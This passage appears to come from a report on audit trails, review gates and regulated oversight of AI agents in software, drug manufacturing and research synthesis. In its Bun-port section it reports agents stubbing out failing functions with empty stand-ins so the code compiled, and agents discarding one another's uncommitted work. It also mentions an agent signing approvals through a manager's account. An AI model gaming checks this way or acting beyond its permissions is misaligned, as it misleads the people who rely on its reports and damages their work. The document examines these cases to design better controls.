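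Checking actions before they run takes longer. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each tool call against a policy and signs a record of the result. That is still negligible compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model call typically takes.

The storage needed depends mostly on how detailed each entry is. The second log in Dai and colleagues' study needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked. In practice it took 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole record at every step and the researchers kept every copy. Srikumar and Nguyen argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026) that it would be impractical for a bank to keep every model call, reasoning step and tool call from agents that handle new customers. The data may also be split among several companies that don't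 share it.

These measurements cover only machine costs, but people's time probably costs more. Engineers have to connect each new tool to the trail, keep the fields consistent and handle requests for access. As an invented example, suppose this upkeep and storage cost the shop $4,000 a month, and the trail saves $600 of investigation time per incident. The trail then saves a net $8,000 in a month with 20 incidents, but loses $3,400 in a month with one. It breaks even at just under seven incidents a month.

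Only incidents where someone finds a useful answer in the trail count towards that total. If that happens in half of them, the shop needs 14 incidents a month for the trail to be worthwhile. A trail can be useful even if nobody reads it every day, despite the common objection that audit trails go unread, but it is a waste if nobody can use it when they need to. A team can test this by choosing one accepted result each month and asking a colleague who wasn't involved to trace it back to its evidence.

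A rare but expensive dispute can also change whether the trail is worth its cost. If the shop has one ordinary incident a month and a 2% monthly chance of a dispute in which good records would save it $200,000, the expected monthly saving is $600 + $4,000 = $4,600, which just about covers the cost of the trail. That saving depends on the quality of a few records, mainly of approvals and payments, so the shop may be able to keep them for much less than $4,000.

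### Personal data and how long to keep it

A shop's agent that reads customer records can fill its log with names, addresses and payment details. The shop then has a second copy of that data to protect, often in a system that more engineers can open. Zhao recommends that the audit record contain only the fields needed to decide whether the agent complied, with limits on who can access it and how long it is stored. To check a refund, an auditor needs the order number and the amount but not the customer's address.

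If the trail must include sensitive content, the team can encrypt that content and store it separately. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can read only those three. In *aiAuthZ*, a clean-up program erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps the entries themselves. Auditors can still verify the chain because it was built from fingerprints of the content.

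Erasure has pitfalls, though. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, deleting one event's key isn't enough, because anyone with the key for the whole batch can recreate the deleted key. They also caution that destroying keys may not always satisfy European data protection law. And a plain fingerprint of something short, such as a phone number, can reveal it, because a computer can fingerprint every possible number until one matches.

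The team also has to choose how much detail to keep and for how long. Suppose the shop's agents generate 100 gigabytes of detailed logs a month, 20 of them from payment work, and 2% of the logs relate to an incident. The table shows how much detail the shop would eventually hold under three policies, all of which keep the minimum record for every task.

| Policy | Detail in storage | Main weakness |
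|---|---|---|
| Keep everything for three years | 3,600 GB | The most personal data to protect and the most material to search |
| Keep payment detail for three years and no other detail | 720 GB | No detail if a supposedly harmless task causes trouble |
| Keep everything for 30 days, and incident detail for three years | About 170 GB | No detail if a fault surfaces after 30 days |

Full recording makes most sense for a new kind of task, when the team doesn't yet know which records it will need. Srikumar and Nguyen favour matching the level of detail to the risk, with more for an agent that checks loan applications than for one that summarises meetings. They also cite network engineers, who log a small sample of traffic, such as one packet in every thousand. Sampling can reveal a general pattern, but it would almost certainly miss a single disputed refund.

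Brief retention saves the most space and deletes personal data soonest, but it works only if the team usually discovers faults before the deadline. If a bank disputes a double charge six weeks after the upgrade, a 30-day limit will have removed the detail nearly two weeks earlier. The shop could instead keep payment detail for six months and other detail for 30 days. Whoever receives a complaint should be able to suspend deletion immediately, without first proving that an agent was at fault.

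## Software change management

Software teams get much of their audit trail without extra work. Version control, the system that stores a program's code, records every accepted change with its time, the account that made it and the code it replaced. An agent normally works on a separate copy, so its changes don't reach customers until someone merges them (adds them to the main code) and releases them. Tests often take minutes. If a bad change still gets through, an engineer can usually revert it (restore the earlier code) with one command.

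All of this reduces both the effort a check takes and the damage a defect does. Software is therefore the easiest field in which to run a gate, but for many changes it's also where a slow gate is hardest to justify.

### Changes that nobody can simply revert

Reverting a change restores code but not data. Suppose an agent cleaning up the online shop's database deletes a column of delivery notes that looks unused. Reverting the change brings back an empty column. The shop could restore last night's backup, but it would lose today's orders unless someone merged them in by hand. A data migration, which moves stored data into a new form, can cause the same problem, and the repair gets harder with every order that arrives in the new form.

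A leaked secret is just as hard to take back. If an agent saves the payment service's password in a public code repository, deleting the file doesn't help much, because version control keeps the old version and strangers may already have copied the password. The shop has to replace the password and find out whether anyone used it.

Other people's programs may also depend on the change. If an agent renames a field in the data the shop sends to its warehouse, the warehouse's software may stop reading orders. Once the warehouse has adapted to the new name, reverting the change breaks its software again.

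Even for code, version control protects only committed changes (those saved to its history). In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes setting many agents to work in the same folder. Within about two minutes, they were running commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes, including one another's. He divided the agents among four separate copies of the code and told them to stop using those commands.

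### The case for few blocking gates

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, which merged about 1,500 changes in five months, made human review optional. The agent reviews its own change, requests reviews from other agents and revises the code until all the reviewers approve it. It then often merges the change itself. When a test fails intermittently, the team tends to run it again later instead of delaying the work.

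This approach suits the team's output. By February 2026, the team had grown to seven engineers. At the team's average rate, they would merge about 25 changes a day, which is too many for one full-time reviewer to read carefully. An agent could also correct most faults in an internal beta soon after someone noticed them.

Lopopolo warns other teams not to expect the same high output without a similar investment in structure and tools. His team started with an empty repository and built the tools for agents from the beginning. Every change gets its own running copy of the application, so the agent can reproduce a bug and test its fix. Automatic checks reject code that breaks fixed rules about which parts may depend on which.

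The corrections also sometimes took a lot of time. The team used to spend every Friday, a fifth of the working week, cleaning up poor code. It later gave most of that job to agents that look for deviations from written principles and propose small repairs. Lopopolo also says nobody yet knows how well the structure of such a code base will hold up over several years.

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, raised a more basic objection in *Harness Engineering - first thoughts* (2026). She points out that the measures all aim to make code easy to maintain, and she finds no verification that the product does what it should. This is slightly too harsh, since Lopopolo describes agents that operate the application and record videos of a bug before and after the fix. But those agents are checking their own work, and his article contains no count of defects or failures, so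 readers can't tell whether the gates were unnecessary or the team just tolerated bugs.

Böckeler also notes that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code. She doubts that older programs are worth converting to this way of working, because they are often so irregular that the new checks would overwhelm the team with alerts.

The preference for light approval is older than coding agents. *Streamlining change approval*, by Google's software delivery research programme DORA, summarises its 2019 finding that teams delivered software more slowly when they needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager. DORA found no evidence that fewer of these teams' changes failed. A plausible reason is that slow approval encourages teams to save up changes for large, infrequent releases, which are riskier.

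That finding is a correlation from a time when people wrote the code. DORA still recommended that a colleague review each change during development, with automatic tests and monitoring to catch what the colleague missed. When agents write the code, colleagues run short of time to review it.

### Human review when output doubles

The best evidence on this comes from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of merged changes per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

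The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Anything that affected everyone at once, such as the target, therefore cancels out. The comparison can't rule out that some developers also changed how they worked in the month they adopted AI.

Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. The main estimate of AI's own effect is smaller, a factor of 1.46. Adopting AI increased output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the gain in older ones could have been due to chance. That fits Böckeler's doubts about older programs.

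The company's volume of changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. By the queue formula, when a reviewer's load doubles from 40% to 80%, people wait six times as long. A reviewer who was already busy more than half the time can't keep up with twice as many changes.

The company coped mostly by sending less work to people:

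| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Despite this, the usual signs of trouble changed little. Developers merged 85% of changes, down from 91%, and the share of changes that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

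This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the dropped human reviews had been stopping many obviously broken changes, reverts should have jumped. A team could fairly conclude that automated review can replace some human review of everyday changes, but not that gates are unnecessary, because this company replaced one kind of check with another.

The flat revert rate is much weaker evidence about serious defects, because engineers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. Without the company's list of reported bugs, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

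The number of reverts can also grow while the revert rate stays stable. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, so customers may have encountered more bad changes even though a smaller share of changes was bad. A change that leaks a password or deletes a column may never be reverted, because reverting wouldn't undo the damage, so the revert rate is least informative for the changes where a gate is most valuable.

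The decline in human review is probably not peculiar to this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, reports that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. It also reports that the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for most of it. A manager who looks only at the overall review rate could miss one engineer whose agents submit hundreds of changes that nobody reads.

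Reviewers don't necessarily concentrate on the riskiest work. *On Autopilot?* (2026), an analysis of open-source projects, found that 79% of merged AI-assisted changes received no review or comment from anyone other than their author. Contributors who had written little of the existing code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The reverse was true for changes written without AI.

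Evidence is mixed on whether AI-written changes take longer to merge. In He and colleagues' data, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' changes merged faster on average than people's. This may be partly because people give agents easier tasks. A team's own records are a better basis for estimating the cost of waiting than either result.

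### The Bun port: an old test suite as the gate

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it mainly in a language called Zig and was tired of fixing memory errors. In May 2026, he used agents to translate about 535,000 lines of it into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such errors. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and the agents ran an unreleased Anthropic model, so he isn't a neutral source.

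The change added more than a million lines, too many for anyone to read in full, so Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. They were written in TypeScript, so they could run unaltered on either version. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Every test had to pass on every supported platform before he would merge. He also checked for himself that the tests were really running, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

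Two reviewer agents also examined each piece of work. They saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and were told to find faults. In one case, they noticed that the new code would free the same memory twice, although it compiled and looked plausible.

The tests and reviews mattered because the agents sometimes took shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. A gate that required only successful compilation would have accepted these. The test suite could also reject working code. One test expected an error when a file contained 25,000 nested tables, but the Rust version used less memory and read the file successfully, so the test failed.

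The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do it by hand. Neither figure includes the years of work behind the tests, and a team without such a suite couldn't copy his method for that price.

Sumner merged the new code on 14 May but didn't treat the merge as a release. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, began using the code on 17 June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, checked his copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number that wasn't yet public. This supports Sumner's claim that Claude Code used the new code before its public release, but not his remark that hardly anyone noticed. Bun (2026) announced the public release on 20 August. In the meantime, the team had run 11 rounds of AI security review and tested Bun's parsers with billions of generated inputs.

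By 8 July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the translation introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One arose because a necessary step was inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from the version users receive, so a feature that refreshes web pages during development stopped working for some users, though it still worked in the developers' version. All 1.4 million checks had missed this fault and another that cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects reached.

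More faults appeared after the public release. About two weeks later, in its notes for version 1.4.1, Bun labelled at least 14 of the 202 fixes as regressions in 1.4.0, meaning things that had worked in an earlier version and then broke. Web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could stop too early. A command for deleting a folder and its contents failed, which affected widely used software from the database company Prisma. It isn't clear how many of these faults came from the translation, because version 1.4.0 also added many new features. Version 1.4.2 then repaired, among other things, two regressions that Bun attributes to 1.4.1, so ordinary development was also producing regressions.

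These faults show a limit to the argument that corrections are easy. Bun's team could correct its own code within hours, but its users had the fault until they installed the next version.

Prisma, an outside user of Bun, gave a mostly favourable account of the Rust version. It tested that version because the stable one had leaked memory and failed to recover its database connections after a pause. The Rust version did better in the tests, and Prisma put it into production. Prisma added that people still needed to review the translated code and audit the parts where Rust's memory checks don't apply. It had a reason to sound confident because it had built a product on Bun, but its customers would have noticed a failure.

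The Bun port had the independent check on behaviour that Böckeler found missing from Lopopolo's account. It also suited a test gate unusually well, because the old program defined the right answer almost everywhere. A new checkout page has no older version to compare with, so its tests can cover only what somebody thought to specify.

### Three changes and their tiers

Suppose the online shop's agents submit a correction to a help page, a new product-recommendation feature, and a database migration that permanently deletes the old customer records after converting them. The feature is behind a switch, so the shop can show it to a few customers and turn it off in seconds.

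The values below are invented. The gate for the help page and the feature is a half-hour human review. The gate for the migration is a rehearsal on a copy of the database, followed by approval from two people.

| | Help-page correction | Feature behind a switch | Irreversible migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a defect (p) | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Loss if it passes (L) | $50 | $400 | $50,000 |
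| Repair at the gate (R) | $10 | $100 | $200 |
| Share of defects caught (d) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Share of sound work blocked (f) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cost of a false block (B) | $20 | $40 | $300 |
| Cost of the check (c) | $50 | $50 | $600 |
| **Saving from caught defects** | **$1.00** | **$27.00** | **$3,984** |
| **Cost of checks and false blocks** | **$50.95** | **$53.40** | **$654** |

The feature is the most likely to be defective, but only the migration's gate saves more than it costs. Even if only 2% of such migrations were defective, the gate would save about $797 and cost about $659.

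A human review of the help page costs about fifty times what it saves. An automatic check for broken links might cost ten cents to run, catch 30% of defects and block 1% of sound corrections. It would save 60 cents per correction and cost 29 cents in total, so it's barely worth having. The page belongs in the light tier, with no human approval.

The feature needs more than that, but it doesn't need a person to approve the merge. If tests and a model reviewer together cost $5 to run, catch half of the defects and block 10% of sound work, they save $22.50 and cost $8.40 including the blocked work, which puts the feature in the standard tier.

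Human review becomes worth its cost when the shop wants to turn the feature on for everyone. About 9% of the features that pass the automatic checks would still be defective. If a defect shown to all customers would cost $2,000, a half-hour review at that point saves about $103 and costs about $54. It is therefore better for the engineer to review the feature before this full release than before the merge. By then she can also look at how it worked for the first few customers.

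The migration belongs in the deep tier, but the shop may be able to make it less dangerous by having the agent write the converted records alongside the old ones and leave the originals alone for two months. If that reduced the loss from a defect to $2,000, the gate would cost $654 to save $144, and the standard checks would be enough for the conversion.

The deletion would still be irreversible, but two months of use should have exposed most errors by then. If the chance of a remaining defect had fallen to 0.5%, another full rehearsal would save about $199 on average, which is less than it costs. A cheap program that compares the old and new records would be a better use of the money. The shop should still require a named person to approve the deletion, and should keep the rehearsal if a $50,000 loss would put it out of business.

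| Tier | Before the merge | Before all customers are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Light: help-page correction | Link check | Nothing further |
| Standard: feature behind a switch | Tests and a model reviewer | A trial with a few customers, then a human review |
| Deep: irreversible migration | Tests, a model reviewer and a rehearsal on a copy | A backup that someone has successfully restored, and two named approvals |

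Scanning for passwords belongs in every tier, because a help-page correction can leak one as easily as a migration can. Suppose one change in 5,000 contains a live password and a leak costs $20,000. A scanner that catches 90% of these passwords saves an average of about $3.60 per change. If each scan costs a cent and one change in 200 triggers a false alarm that costs $5 to clear up, the scanner costs less than four cents per change.

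The release system can use the deep tier for any change that deletes stored data or alters the format of data that other companies receive. File type alone isn't enough to choose the tier. A help page with a wrong command for deleting old files can destroy a customer's data, so pages with commands need at least the standard tier.

DORA warns against sending all changes through the same approval process, because reviewers then can't give the risky ones enough attention. It also advises making the normal process fast enough for emergencies. If a deep-tier approval takes two days and the shop's checkout is down, someone will find a way around the gate. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and then track which code people no longer read. The shop could list each month the files that agents changed and nobody opened. If the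 refund code appears on that list, the rules for assigning tiers need correcting.

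## Regulated review

Unlike the online shop, a company that makes medicines often can't drop a control just because it costs more than it saves. The law requires the company to keep some records and to have people make some decisions. The company can apply the required control, find another lawful way to do the work, or not do the work. It shouldn't weigh the control against the likely fine for ignoring it.

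Suppose a drug maker needs a new cleaning procedure. An employee would take $200 of working time to draft it and an agent would cost $10, but the quality department must spend $40 reviewing either draft. The agent saves $190, because the company would pay for the review anyway. If the agent's draft took twice as long to review, the extra $40 would reduce the saving to $150. The break-even condition still applies to anything the company adds beyond the legal minimum.

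The company also has to know how firm each requirement is. A law binds the company, guidance describes a way to comply that an agency will accept, and a draft may still change.

### Medicines and medical devices

In the United States, companies that keep legally required drug or device records on a computer must follow Part 11 of Title 21 of the federal regulations, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997). Part 11 doesn't mention AI.

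The system must generate a secure, time-stamped audit trail of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record. Changes must not obscure the earlier information. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record, and inspectors may read and copy it.

Under Part 11, an electronic signature must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Each signature belongs to one person, and nobody else may use it. If a drug company's agent signed required records through a manager's account, as the agent at Manji's startup did with approvals, that would violate the rule. The agent should have its own account so the audit trail separates its entries from the manager's.

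Part 11 governs how companies keep the records that other regulations require. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives two examples in *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). Evidence that a system reliably checks materials before production would generally fall under Part 11. Routine activity logs that a program saves at startup would not, if the company doesn't need them to show that the software works. By the same reasoning, much of an agent's raw output may fall outside Part 11 unless the company relies on it as evidence.

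That document is guidance for makers of medical devices, who may choose another approach. But they have a binding duty to validate any software they use in production or quality management, which means establishing that it is fit for its intended use. The FDA has said it will be lenient about validation under Part 11 itself, but this leniency doesn't cover production and quality software.

The corresponding European Union texts are still changing. Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice covers computer systems, and a new Annex 22 would cover AI. According to Ireland's medicines regulator, HPRA (2026), the consultation on a revised Annex 11 closed in October 2025. GMP Publishing's *EMA New Plans for the EU GMP Guide* gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for the final version. Until then, the existing Annex 11 applies.

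Annex 22 is less settled. The draft advised companies not to use generative AI in critical manufacturing applications, but the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began to reconsider after a consultation in 2025. It was still considering the results when it announced its *Good manufacturing practice* workshop for the summer of 2026. At the workshop, the EMA asked experts what safeguards could make such use acceptable, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits regardless of safeguards. A company that lets an agent make critical decisions now may have to redesign the process later, so it would be safer to have the agent prepare evidence and a qualified person decide.

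### Matching the evidence to the harm

The FDA's guidance tells manufacturers to do more testing where a software failure could hurt someone. It explicitly covers AI tools. Suppose a company makes infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein. An agent reads the certificate that comes with each batch of tubing, compares it with the company's specification and reports whether the batch is acceptable. The company could apply the guidance as follows:

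1. It states the intended use. The agent inspects production materials, so the company must validate it. It wouldn't have to validate a program it used only for ordinary email.
2. It lists the failures that are reasonably foreseeable, even if they are unlikely. The agent might misread a decimal point, skip a page or use an old specification.
3. It asks whether any of these could foreseeably lead to an unsafe pump. If so, the agent poses what the FDA calls a high process risk.
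4. It chooses tests to match that risk.
5. It takes account of other controls. If the company pressure-tests every finished pump, it may need less testing of the agent.
6. It records the intended use, the risk, the tests, any problems and how it resolved them, its conclusion, and who did the testing and when.

The answer to step 3 depends on what happens after the agent reports:

| | A qualified person checks the tubing before use | The agent's report releases the tubing |
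|---|---|---|
| Process risk | Not high | High |
| What determines the amount of testing | Possible disruption to production | Possible harm to a patient |
| Suitable tests | Testers try to cause mistakes with blurred scans and unusual units | A fixed set of certificates with expected verdicts, run repeatedly |
| Test record | A summary of what the testers tried and what went wrong | A detailed test plan and a result for every case, with an authorised signature |

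These are typical choices rather than fixed requirements. The FDA notes that unscripted tests sometimes suit a high-risk function better.

How much evidence the company needs depends heavily on the person in the first column. A similar example in the guidance is based on the assumption that a qualified person who receives the wrong materials will reject them. If the person in the first column only glances at the agent's report and signs, the second column describes the process more accurately.

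Repeated runs are especially important for an agent because it may give different verdicts on the same certificate. If it rejects all 300 certificates in a varied set of faulty ones, the company can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than about 1% of similar faulty certificates. That is useful for tubing with small cosmetic faults, but it may not be enough if one weak tube could kill a patient.

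The company also has to keep the agent in a validated state. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the company should reassess the risk and repeat the relevant tests. For some high-risk devices that need the FDA's approval before sale, the company may also have to notify the agency when it changes production software. If the change could foreseeably compromise safety, the guidance recommends a 30-day notice. Otherwise, the annual report may be enough.

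### Decisions about people

The EU AI Act (2024) places duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Its strictest rules for ordinary business use apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess people's credit. A bank would be a deployer if it bought such a system and a provider if it developed its own.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

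Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority, and keep the logs they control for at least the same six months. If the provider hosts the agent, the bank may control only some of the logs, so the contract should specify how the bank will get the rest.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for credit assessment and other stand-alone uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

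The amendment, which the European Union published in July 2026, left the wording of the four articles unchanged, but it lets the European Commission limit some duties for AI in regulated products where product law already gives equivalent protection. These include the duties in Articles 12, 14 and 19, but not those in Article 26. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify the cases. A device maker may therefore be wise to wait before building a separate logging system solely for the Act.

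A bank has less reason to wait, because EU data protection law already applies to the personal data its agent handles and customers can already dispute a refusal. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short for these disputes. Suppose storing the log of each credit application costs one cent a month. Keeping it for two years instead of six months would cost an extra 18 cents. If one application in 1,000 led to a dispute in those extra 18 months, and the log saved $400 of staff time per dispute, the average saving would be 40 cents per application. Keeping the logs longer would then save more than it cost, provided that data protection law allowed it.

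Banks also use agents to review documents without assessing anyone's credit, for example to search 2,000 supplier contracts for a missing clause. This work may fall outside the high-risk category, but the bank's ordinary rules on records and governance still cover it. Even for high-risk systems, financial institutions keep the logs Article 19 of the Act requires as part of the records they maintain under EU financial services law. If they follow that law's rules on internal governance, they also satisfy the monitoring duty in Article 26. A compliance officer should therefore add the agent's logs to the bank's existing retention schedule instead of creating a separate archive for AI.

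### A drug maker that relied on an agent

In October 2025, FDA inspectors visited a Michigan manufacturer of homeopathic drugs. The company told them it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records to comply with FDA rules. The FDA's April warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), found that the company had failed to review these documents properly.

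Purolea had also distributed drugs without first validating its production process, a legally required step that shows the process reliably gives the intended result. When inspectors raised this, the company said it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

The letter gives no cost in dollars. Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA sent the letter, but it still had to explain how it would verify the products still on sale. The FDA advised the company to hire a qualified consultant and audit the whole operation if it wanted to resume production.

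The inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The letter doesn't show whether Purolea would have stopped production over the AI documents alone.

A careful reading of those documents might not have exposed the missing validation, because every procedure could have been accurate even though no validation report existed. *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that companies remain responsible for omissions in AI-generated work as well as errors.

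A checklist of required steps would have caught this, provided a qualified person took the steps directly from the regulations. A fail-closed gate could then hold back every product until someone supplies evidence for each step. The agent could help find the evidence, but it shouldn't decide what belongs on the list.

The letter also states that if Purolea uses an agent for such work again, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation. The quality unit is the group in a drug company that approves or rejects materials, procedures and products. The regulations cited in the letter also apply to other drug makers.

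### A 300-document compliance file

Suppose another drug company is opening a second production line for a skin cream, and an agent spends four days preparing the compliance file. (The figures in this example are invented.) Before it starts, the head of quality lists the requirements that apply to the new line. The agent then prepares 300 documents:

| Documents | What the agent does | What a person must decide | What the company must retain |
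|---|---|---|---|
| 60 specifications, procedures and production instructions | Writes them | Whether each one is correct and complies with the rules | The signed version and its history of changes |
| 60 summaries of evidence | Writes them and links each to its sources | Whether the records support each summary | The signed summary and the records it cites |
| 180 test results, certificates and training records | Finds them and copies them into the file | Whether the set is complete and relevant | The original records, with any later changes visible |

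Someone from the quality unit has to make all of these decisions. The company also needs evidence that the production process works, which the agent can't provide by writing about the process. People have to run it and test the cream.

If each of the 60 specifications, procedures and instructions takes half an hour to review, the reviewer needs 30 hours. The agent should therefore hand over about 15 a day from the first day instead of all 60 on the last evening. That gives her a manageable amount to read each day, and if the agent has been using an outdated template, she can stop it after 15 documents.

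The company may not have to keep the agent's search history or abandoned notes. It could delete them 30 days after the quality unit clears the file, unless it relies on them as evidence. But once the agent creates or changes a required record, the Part 11 audit trail has to cover that action. The company's procedures should state when a draft becomes a required record, so that people don't disagree later.

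The company can then consider extra checks on the 60 documents the agent wrote from scratch. Suppose 10% of these are defective and the required review catches 70% of the defects, leaving 3% of the documents with one. Correcting a defect before production costs $100, and correcting it afterwards costs $3,000. Each false block costs $20. The table adds the checks one after another, so each can find only what the earlier ones missed:

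| Extra check | Price per document | Remaining defects caught | Sound documents blocked | Saving from caught defects | Cost with false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that compares limits and quantities across documents | $5 | 30% | 5% | $26.10 | $5.97 |
| A model reviewer in a fresh session | $3 | 20% | 20% | $12.18 | $6.92 |
| A second human review | $40 | 40% | 0% | $19.49 | $40.00 |

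The program and the model reviewer are worth adding, but the second human review isn't, because the first review already removes most of the defects. If 10% of documents were still defective, a second review would save $116 and cost $40, so the company would overvalue it by ignoring the checks it already has.

A second human review could still be worthwhile for the few documents that control the strength of the cream. If a defect in one of these would cost $50,000, the review would save about $335 on average. The company could limit the second review to these documents.

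The 180 copied records need a different check. A program can compare each copy with the original using very little compute, but it can't detect a record the agent failed to find. To identify missing records, the reviewer needs the head of quality's list of requirements.

The company should try out the optional checks before writing them into its formal procedures. The FDA criticized Purolea's quality unit for not ensuring that procedures were "established or followed". If a company makes the model reviewer a formal step and then skips it, an inspector can treat the omission as a violation, even though no law requires an AI review.

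### Paperwork and better decisions

Critics object that compliance rules produce paperwork without improving decisions. Purolea, for example, had specifications, procedures and production records, the kinds of documents the rules call for, but it hadn't established that its process worked. Agents make this problem worse. They can write a plausible procedure in minutes, so a detailed document no longer suggests that someone spent time thinking about the subject.

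People can also sign records without properly reviewing them. When someone signs several records in one session, Part 11 requires the full set of credentials, such as a user name and password, only for the first. After that, a password can be enough. The signature rule would allow the head of quality to sign 60 records in ten minutes, and the log would show 60 valid signatures. Green's warning about false security applies to approvals like these.

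The FDA seems to accept part of this criticism. In its 2026 guidance, it advises device makers to collect no more evidence than they need and to use existing digital logs instead of screenshots and paper copies. The agency also expects a risk-based approach to direct more attention to product quality, but the guidance offers no measurements to support this.

But many of the rules require more than documents. Drug makers have to test their ingredients and, where necessary, check each batch for harmful microbes. A failed test can keep a contaminated product off the market. Records also let an outsider discover that a company skipped a test. At Purolea, inspectors compared what the company had done with what the law required and found the missing validation that the agent's documents hadn't revealed.

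This single case, which comes from the regulator's own account, can't show whether companies with more complete records generally make safer products. DORA's finding on outside approval of software changes is a reason to doubt that they do, but those approvals didn't involve laboratory tests, so the finding is weak evidence about the most valuable checks in drug manufacturing.

A company can judge a review record by asking whether an agent could have written it without anyone doing the check. An agent can easily write "The quality unit reviewed this procedure," but it would have much more trouble producing a result that an outside laboratory sent directly to the quality unit. A reviewer's note that the maximum mixing temperature should be 40°C instead of 60°C falls in between. An agent could invent the note, but a colleague can compare it with the two versions of the procedure to see whether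 the reviewer found a real mistake.

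## Research synthesis

Research synthesis has neither the online shop's test suite nor the drug maker's list of legal requirements, because nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

Suppose a hospital asks an agent whether text-message reminders help patients take their blood-pressure tablets. Over three days, the agent searches medical databases, discards papers that don't fit the question, copies the results of the remaining trials into a table and writes a report with 200 cited claims. It concludes that reminders work. The doctor reading the report sees its conclusion and citations, but not the papers the agent discarded or never found.

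### Errors at each stage

| Stage | Typical error | Could a later reader see it? | Cheapest useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The agent misses relevant studies | Only if the reader already knows of them | A specialist lists ten studies beforehand and looks for them in the results |
| Screening | The agent discards a relevant study | Only if the agent keeps a list of what it discarded | A person rereads the closest calls |
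| Data extraction | The agent copies the wrong number, or the right number for the wrong group | Yes, if the table gives the page | A program looks for each number in the quoted passage, and a person checks those behind the main result |
| Linking claims to sources | The source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim | Yes, by opening the source | A program confirms that the source exists, and a reviewer reads the passage |
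| Drawing conclusions | The report claims more than the studies show | Often, if the reader knows the field | An expert looks at the table of results before reading the agent's argument |

A false citation is easier to detect than a missed study because it gives the reader something to look up. Suppose an agent preparing a report for a doctor finds eight trials of equal size, in which reminders raised the share of patients who took their tablets by an average of 6 percentage points. If it missed two trials of the same size that found no effect, the average across all ten is 4.8 points. The doctor would have the wrong number even if every citation in the report were accurate.

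Finding missed studies requires a second search, which can also be used to estimate roughly how many are still missing. Suppose the first search finds 80 relevant studies, the second finds 60, and 48 appear in both. The second search found 48 of the first one's 80, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all relevant studies, there are about 100 (60 / 0.6). Together the two searches found 92, so about eight are missing. This only works if the searches tend to miss different studies. Two sessions of the same model using the same database will probably miss many of the same ones, which makes the estimate of missing studies too low.

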